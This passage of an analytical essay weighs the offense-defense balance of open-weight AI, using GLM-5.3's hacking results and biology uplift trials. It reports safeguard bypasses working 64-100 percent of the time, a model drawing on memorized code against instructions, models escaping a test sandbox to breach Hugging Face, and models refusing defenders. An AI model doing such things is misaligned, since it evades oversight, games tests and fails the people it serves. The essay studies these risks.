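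Defenders can gain time by slowing attackers down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models several layers of defense and finds that small changes in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders get past each layer, correspond to exponential changes in the number of attacks defenders can withstand. Defenders who lost a modest amount of relative speed would therefore withstand far fewer attacks.

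### Defenses that cannot cover every attack

Some defenses never reach the point where more investment by both sides favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If it fires one interceptor at each missile, and each has an 80 percent chance of success, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. More spending by both sides therefore only helps the attacker. With unlimited interceptors, the ship could in principle block every path through the air, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

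Growing investment eventually favors the defender if full protection at any one point stops an attack there and the defender can afford full protection at every point. Software can meet both conditions if defenders find and patch nearly all its flaws. The warship does not meet the second condition, because its defender cannot afford to protect every point fully.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest that the answer depends on the type of defense. Vaccines fail the second condition if an attacker can design around them, as Esvelt fears. The air filters in Buterin's scenario could meet that condition if enough buildings had them.

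Defenders also can't count on better AI to protect them. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent made with a weaker model. Once AI is nearly as good at a task as it can get, having more computing power may give a defender no advantage.

### What publication adds for each side

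In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing research that could be misused does more to help people misuse it or to help others stop them. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, when many AI researchers defended publication with arguments borrowed from computer security. Security researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and later tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this practice often made sense for software, but that AI researchers had no reason to assume it would work for AI.

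Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other anyway, or if they can't understand or use it. It therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". They note that a model's weights are especially useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model. An AI that explains each step could extend the zone to people who couldn't have used a scientific paper.

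How much publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether a fix exists and how fast it can spread. Publication teaches them little if they already knew about the danger. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders. Attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy provides limited protection. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update can deliver it to millions of computers.

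Publishing instructions for making a dangerous virus helps attackers much more than defenders. Few people could work out the instructions alone, so publication gives attackers knowledge they would otherwise lack. Defenders may have no good vaccine or treatment, and HIV still has no vaccine. Even a good defense has to be manufactured, then provided in clinics or installed in buildings. Knowing how to make a weapon may also contribute very little to stopping it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

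Weaknesses outside biology can also be hard to fix once they are disclosed. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He admitted that the only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks all over the world by hand. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognize each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh benefits such as scientific progress or public oversight of laboratories.

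### Marginal risk

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI assessed its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a fuller method for measuring marginal risk, which compares an open model with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then establishes how much of this harm already occurs and what defenses exist. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the harm more likely or more serious, and assesses how easily society could strengthen its defenses. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

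They apply this method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same ones, and there was no evidence in early 2024 that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without special skills produce them, sometimes on a phone, and the images had already harmed real people. The method therefore doesn't automatically favor openness.

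Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven studies of misuse and found gaps in six, including the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues. They say these gaps don't make the studies wrong, but do make them insufficient to show that open models increase the danger. Their conclusion about hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't shift the balance dramatically. Those assumptions were reasonable in 2024, but they need checking again for models like GLM-5.3. The researchers also say their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and any unforeseen dangers.

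### Small additions to a growing risk

The result of any such comparison depends on the baseline. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it, and the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical questions related to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so gpt-oss added little to what was already available. But the best models also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Compared with having no AI, people who downloaded any of these models gained a great deal, at least as far as a written test can show.

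*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers use inconsistent baselines when they report the risk a new model adds. If they compare each new model only with the latest ones, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. Published weights stay available, so the baseline risk can fall only if defenses improve.

Some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI warns in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that one careless company could then lead many others to lower their standards at once. A LessWrong post titled *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can make the marginal risk of each release look smaller by releasing models more often, and that ten companies each adding 1 percent risk a month would together add about 10 percent.

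Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that researchers may publish something because somebody else soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, five companies could each truthfully say that another would have published anyway, and none would count as responsible for a danger they created together.

Supporters of open release can reply that a company controls only its own decision, and that withholding a model achieves nothing if four equivalent models are available. That is correct if the other developers would publish theirs, but it doesn't settle how much danger society should accept. To address that, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends a fixed limit on risk, and notes that stronger defenses can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

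### Signs of an offense-dominant domain

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is probably not very useful to decide which side has the advantage, since the goal is to strengthen defense either way. But a developer about to publish a model's weights can't avoid the question, because it can't take them back if the answer turns out to be offense. The theory suggests several features that people can look for beforehand. The more of them a domain has, the more likely it is to be offense-dominant:

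- Developing a defense takes longer than preparing the attack.
- Many separate people or organizations have to install the defense, and past experience shows that a large share of them do so late or never.
- Attackers have more methods to choose from than defenders can cover, or new methods appear faster than defenders can block the old ones.
- Knowing how to carry out the attack does little to help anyone stop it.
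- Attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders mainly lack things it can't supply quickly, such as factories, staff or new equipment.
- A single success can spread on its own or cause damage that nobody can repair.

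## Evidence from cybersecurity: the release of GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model with exceptional hacking skills and let only selected defenders use it. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has nearly the same skills. People had predicted in the spring what would happen if such a model became public, so the months since August are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on open release. However, there is no control group, and by August companies also offered closed models with similar skills, so the effects of GLM-5.3 are hard to isolate.

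### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to steal data or take control. Building a reliable exploit used to require expertise that few people had. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

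Outside testers also saw a large jump. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in three of its ten attempts. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws to measure how far a model can take an exploit. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview reached the top result, running any code it chose, on 21 of the flaws. The only other model to reach that result did so on two flaws, with the help of proprietary tools. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests and judged the model a major advance in building exploits.

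Anthropic kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave early access to large technology, security and financial organizations. The Linux Foundation and 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software also joined, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Fasano and colleagues report that participants used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Defenders may have repaired only some of these flaws before attackers got a similar model.

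Glasswing was an adaptation buffer of the kind Toner recommends, except that a private company chose who got protection first. A hospital outside the program benefited only if a participant fixed software the hospital used and the hospital then installed the fix.

### Z.ai delays, then publishes

On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and would meanwhile give access only to selected security partners. Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). In the same article, a researcher at Concordia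 AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying an open release.

A downloaded copy includes only one of those safeguards, the trained refusals. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. It then released all 320 billion parameters under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts those permanent controls with Z.ai's temporary ones.

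Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about twenty weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. That gap is within the four to seven months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured for slightly older open models. Z.ai's own delay added only two weeks to this buffer, and the rest was the time Z.ai took to catch up.

A less noticed warning in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, is that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, so it must have expected some improvement in this area.

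GLM-5.2's weights were already public, and a rich and skilled group could evidently have trained them into a much more dangerous model without waiting for Z.ai. A safety test that examined GLM-5.2 only as published would have missed this potential. OpenAI tried to find such potential in gpt-oss before release by training the model for malicious tasks.

### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an assessment on September 17, and Anthropic published another on September 29.

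CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A grading program runs each exploit the model submits and awards up to 16 points, depending on how much control the exploit gains. CAISI let GLM-5.3 try each flaw three times and counted the best result. It concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. In July CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help build exploits.

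In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent). If the attempts were independent, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also found that simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

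Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers or governments come to see open ones as dangerous. The law firm Mishcon de Reya examines this conflict of interest in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It credits Anthropic with proposing to exempt smaller developers from testing, but argues that AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The conflict matters most for the comparison of safeguards, because Anthropic chose the techniques and tested its own product. Testers with different interests got similar results on GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, so the conflict matters less there.

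One of them was Japan's AI safety institute, whose report of October 30 is the subject of 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The article also gives the other organizations' results on ExploitBench:

| Tester | GLM-5.3's average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | about 8.7 |
| CAISI, best of three attempts | about 9.8 |
| Japan's institute, first setup | 0.61 |
| Japan's institute, corrected setup | 8.34 |

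The Japanese institute's first result badly underestimated GLM-5.3. The model scored far below GLM-5.2, and the institute found from its records that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading program in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings that control how the model receives its instructions and its own earlier reasoning, its score rose almost fourteenfold. With the corrected setup, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control on eight flaws, compared with one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The run of 41 tasks cost about $680.

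This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a test to decide whether a developer may publish a model. An official who had stopped after the first run would have approved GLM-5.3 as harmless. The institute warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks it, since people with the weights can change the tools and instructions. The institute had also reported on October 2 that advanced exploit-building had spread to open models only to a limited extent, but the open model it had tested was GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 had by then been public for a month.

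High scores on ExploitBench don't mean that a model can break into a working browser, because the test runs V8 without the browser's other protections. The flaws are also old enough that the model's training data could include published explanations of them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a security company, found signs of this problem in a different test. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which made the planted changes easier to spot. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular had forbidden it.

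Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the leading closed models did better. Memorized code is less likely to explain these successes, because the model had to choose a route through a network and recover from its mistakes.

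### Attacks before the update arrives

All of these tests used simulations or isolated pieces of software. Epoch AI came closer to a real attack by studying the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in the open, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it, and a skilled reader can work out which flaw it repairs. In the past, few attackers had the skill and time to exploit this gap.

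In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had up to 48 hours per version. It produced a working attack on all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a malicious web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, although the researchers told the model it was a security exercise.

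Six successes in six attempts is a strong result from a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 61 percent would still succeed all six times about once in twenty tries. The attempts also weren't independent, because every attack on the most recent versions relied partly on the same additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so repeating the experiment would probably be harder. The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, partly to build a realistic test environment.

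The same approach failed against Google Chrome, on which Epoch spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, Anthropic got a reliable attack on Chrome from a lighter version of GLM-5.3 for $20.40. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch was trying to attack current versions of Chrome, whereas an exploit for a flaw that Google has already repaired works only on people who haven't updated.

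Browser makers can greatly shorten the patch gap by releasing updates more often. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random point in the weekly cycle and attackers need two days to build an exploit from it. Users would be exposed for an average of 1.8 days before the update came out, or three days if attackers needed only 12 hours. With daily updates, attackers who needed two days would always be too late, and those who needed 12 hours would have about three hours on average. Real gaps can be longer, because a fix may spend time in a test version first and many people are slow to restart their browsers.

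Ament and colleagues recommend faster releases and suggest that developers keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. Secrecy may not work for long, since Anthropic has shown that a Mythos model can work out what a fix does from the finished program on Windows, where the source code isn't public. Epoch hasn't tested whether open models can do the same.

### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Two of the best known were PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a widely used platform for storing and managing code. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in reported flaws and cites a Wall Street Journal article about the strain on emergency response teams.

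The surge came about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 caused it. Participants in Glasswing had been searching critical software for flaws with a closed model since April, and other companies had strong models too. Criminals and spies generally keep the flaws they find to themselves, so a rise in disclosures mostly reflects work by defenders. Black October could also lead to new attacks, because each published fix can show attackers where to look, as the Firefox study demonstrated.

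Reports of actual attacks are a better guide to harm, but not all of those that mention AI involve open-weight models. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out a series of actions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. The attack is evidence that attackers use freely available AI software, but it can't count as harm from the release of GLM-5.3 because it took place before the model's weights were public. Japan's institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud computers they had hijacked. Those reports establish how the attackers worked, but not how much damage the models added.

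The largest loss of the autumn was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that the American authorities held North Korea responsible. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools, according to Futurism (2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Nothing in these accounts supports counting the theft against open models, despite its timing.

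Investigators may also miss attacks that involved open models, since no developer sees the requests made to them. An exploit that GLM-5.3 wrote may look much like one written by a human or another model, so the number of attacks publicly attributed to open models will probably be lower than the true number.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who covers open models in his newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

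Lambert was responding to forecasts he considered exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in practically all software. Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing had warned more cautiously that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert treated this alarm as a prediction that open models would soon cripple computer infrastructure, and he thought events were about to disprove it.

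On October 30 he said he still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and pointed out that he isn't a security expert. He now thought the word "fine" suited people who already expected AI to bring a difficult period, but understated the trouble to everyone else. He expected the software industry to go through an expensive change in how it works, and he gave more credit to AI safety advocates who had predicted instability in measured terms. The chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital services, but he warned that this could change, and that it wouldn't take much to go from technology companies working extra hard to public infrastructure going down. He also noted that finding an exploit is only one step, since a hacker with the Firefox exploit would still need to get people to visit the malicious page.

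Lambert's evidence about August doesn't settle his question about April, because Glasswing's participants had been looking for flaws for almost five months when GLM-5.3 came out. If attackers had received Mythos Preview on April 7, they would have had it before most of that work began. According to the scaling theory, such a head start can decide who benefits from a powerful tool. An autumn with little damage from attacks would be equally compatible with his view that the danger was exaggerated and with the view that withholding the model gave defenders enough time to prevent the worst. Telling these apart would require knowing how many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit were unrepaired in April but fixed by August.

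Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task, such as building exploits, limits most cybercrime. Criminals also have to break in, stay hidden, move through a network and run a business. A private AI agent that helps with all of these could change cybercrime even if it never found an unknown flaw. If Saxe is right, the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 matters less than ExploitBench scores suggest, and the damage should show up as a gradual increase in ordinary crime, which anyone watching for a single disaster could easily miss.

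### Defenders with an open model

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders, and some evidence supports this. The company says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some flaws that are around 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. SC Media classes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers asked for it.

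Z.ai can run the searches itself without publishing any weights, much as Glasswing's participants found their flaws with a closed model. Publishing weights helps defenders most when they need a capable model and no company has given them access to one, or when a closed model refuses to help.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models reportedly broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of their usual refusals turned down, and they escaped from the test environment and reached the internet. According to Mishcon de Reya, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in and reported it to the police before anyone knew which models were responsible. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

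Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 after American frontier models declined to help, Axios reported, citing the company. Axios describes the open model as a tool for investigating the breach, while Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that it helped contain the attack. This small difference matters because someone trying to stop an intruder often can't wait a few hours for a closed model's developer to grant an exception, as an investigator can.

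The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument against relying entirely on closed models. The attacking models were closed, and their developer had loosened their restrictions for its own purposes, while Hugging Face faced the full restrictions that protect the public. Mishcon de Reya concludes from this that companies' safeguards mainly hamper people who follow the rules. It adds that models often refuse requests from security professionals, even those with written permission to test a system. It favors graded access with real accountability. A program that approved defenders in advance could have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had enrolled before the attack.

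The incident provides less support for publishing the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face, even though it reached the highest level of control on none of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test. A defender reading logs and tracing an intruder needs a model that will discuss attacks freely, not necessarily one that can build the best exploits. If weaker open models can meet most emergency needs, a developer could hold back a stronger one for several months without leaving defenders helpless.

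### How far the episode supports offense dominance

GLM-5.3 made attacks cheaper, but offense dominance also depends on the cost of defense. Once the preparation was done, a thousand dollars and two days were enough to attack the current version of a browser with 200 million users. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the cost of shortening Mozilla's patch gap, or for the total cost of the Black October repairs. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between attack and defense.

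The evidence suggests that the balance between attack and defense varies within cybersecurity. Mozilla could fix the flaw that Epoch reported and send the update to its users. Browser makers have already moved to weekly releases, and each can make all its users safer by releasing fixes even faster. A hospital with old equipment depends on a supplier to write the fix and on its own overworked staff to install it, and it may not be able to stop using the machine during the update. GLM-5.3 is equally available to attackers of either target. Any lasting advantage for attackers is therefore more likely to appear in neglected systems than in browsers, and studies of browsers won't detect it.

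By early December 2026 the weights had been public for about fourteen weeks, which is too short a time to rule out rare disasters. Even if open models had raised the rate to an average of one major disaster a year, there would be a 76 percent chance of none in the first fourteen weeks. Serious attacks also take time to prepare. The Binance thieves worked for months, so a group that began a similar operation with GLM-5.3 in September might not have finished. Victims of espionage may not discover it for years.

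Moonshot AI scheduled the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for early November, and early results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at cybersecurity work. Harm that appears in 2027 could therefore come from either model, or from closed ones. Meanwhile, defenders are reducing the stock of flaws that accumulated over decades, and Lambert expects the rise in disclosures to level off eventually. Whether attackers gain from the transition depends partly on how many of those flaws remain unfixed when stronger models arrive.

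Lawfare has argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos-class model on a desktop machine, and should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans. The case for preparation is hard to dispute for the capabilities GLM-5.3 already has, since nobody can recall the weights. The months since August are a much weaker argument for publishing future models, because the defenders' record depends on being able to recover from failures. After each known failure in this episode, people could still repair the software, replace the stolen passwords or rebuild the system.

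## Evidence from biology

An engineered pandemic would give defenders far less chance to recover than a cyberattack does, so biology is the field where people most often say that attack beats defense. Direct evidence is scarce because nobody can ethically test whether AI helps a terrorist start an epidemic. Researchers study harmless substitutes instead, and AI has so far helped people much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

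### Why a pathogen has the advantage

A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker who infects the first victims spends nothing on the rest. If a release infected 100 people and the total doubled every week, the total would pass six billion in 26 weeks. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or stay home, but the attacker's costs don't grow with the number of victims, while the defender's do. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make doses for everyone, and somebody has to give the injections.

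Offense has the advantage in biology mainly because vaccines arrive late, not because they cost too much. The United States first paid Pfizer about $20 a dose for its COVID-19 vaccine. At that price, two doses for everyone on Earth would cost about $320 billion. An attacker would spend a tiny fraction of that, but governments could afford it, since it is only about 0.3 percent of a year's world output and far less than COVID-19 itself cost.

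In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei described biological defense as a "multi-year operational task". The response to Covid-19 suggests that this is true of protecting the world, but not of producing a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, the American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May, and British and American regulators authorized the first vaccine in December, after about 11 months of development and testing. Delivery took much longer. At the end of 2021, about 58 percent of the world's people had received at least one dose, and in the poorest countries fewer than one in ten had.

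How those 11 months were spent supports Amodei more than the total does. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of seeing the genome. Nearly all the remaining time went into trials and manufacturing, which AI will probably shorten less than it shortens design. Vaccine makers may therefore gain less from a model than attackers do. COVID-19 was also a fairly favorable case for defenders, because scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. On the other hand, the next defenders would start with mRNA vaccine factories that barely existed in 2020.

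### Novices in a real laboratory

All this assumes that AI can give attackers the skill they lack. Researchers call it "uplift" when AI improves someone's ability to do a harmful task. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory test of uplift.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters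 that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the AI group had help similar to what a downloaded model offers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, which 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group managed. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

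So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real attack would be, because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. On the other hand, AI may have looked less useful than it could be, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use it and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

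Better models could change the result if the AI group failed because the models gave bad advice, but they may not change much if the group lacked practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers from SecureBio and the research organization RAND found a good deal of bad advice when they went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the task, so the success rate in the lab work was 41 percent rather than 21 percent. The lab work was therefore less of an obstacle than it had seemed from the original count.

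That figure may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable, but only another trial can test it. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. That is little money compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the time is a bigger problem because developers may replace the models before the results come out.

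### Newer models and open weights

AI gives novices much more help with biology done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices who had only the internet. AI gave no advantage on one long task for which everyone received the most important paper. The researchers suspect that AI helps people find such a paper more than it helps them understand it.

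People with some training may gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, explains that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In a 2026 Anthropic test, PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic scenario significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, though reviewers considered none of the plans fully workable. The users in the five worrying cases that Anthropic published in September were also scientists, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). A trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about what people with scientific training could do.

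The best-known early study of open-weight models is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded that even a maliciously trained version of gpt-oss was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its threshold for high biological risk. They thought gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models.

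Developers have since published much stronger models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months after o3. In November the American startup Reflection AI published an open model called Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, on a test of 100 questions about practical laboratory work on human pathogens that could serve as weapons. A score of 31 percent is better than the median expert's on questions in their own specialty. All 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, and Beam scored highest.

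Reflection AI still rates Beam's marginal biological risk as "Limited", because people can already download similar open models. A model can therefore know more about dangerous pathogens than any other without counting as an added danger. The company also ran a trial in which 20 people used either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus. They did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. The trial compared two AI models, so it couldn't establish how much either one helps beyond what people can find on the internet.

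Most of these models also answer dangerous questions readily. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk requests that a model for the general public should refuse. The most cautious model refused 77 percent and Beam refused 65 percent, but ten of the 13 refused 36 percent or less. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

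### The skeptics' case

Skeptics can point out that these alarming scores come from written questions. The models in the Active Site trial also outscored experts on such questions, yet they gave novices little help in the laboratory. Before the trial, biology specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. The true figures were far lower, and the predicted gap between the groups didn't appear. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, by Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

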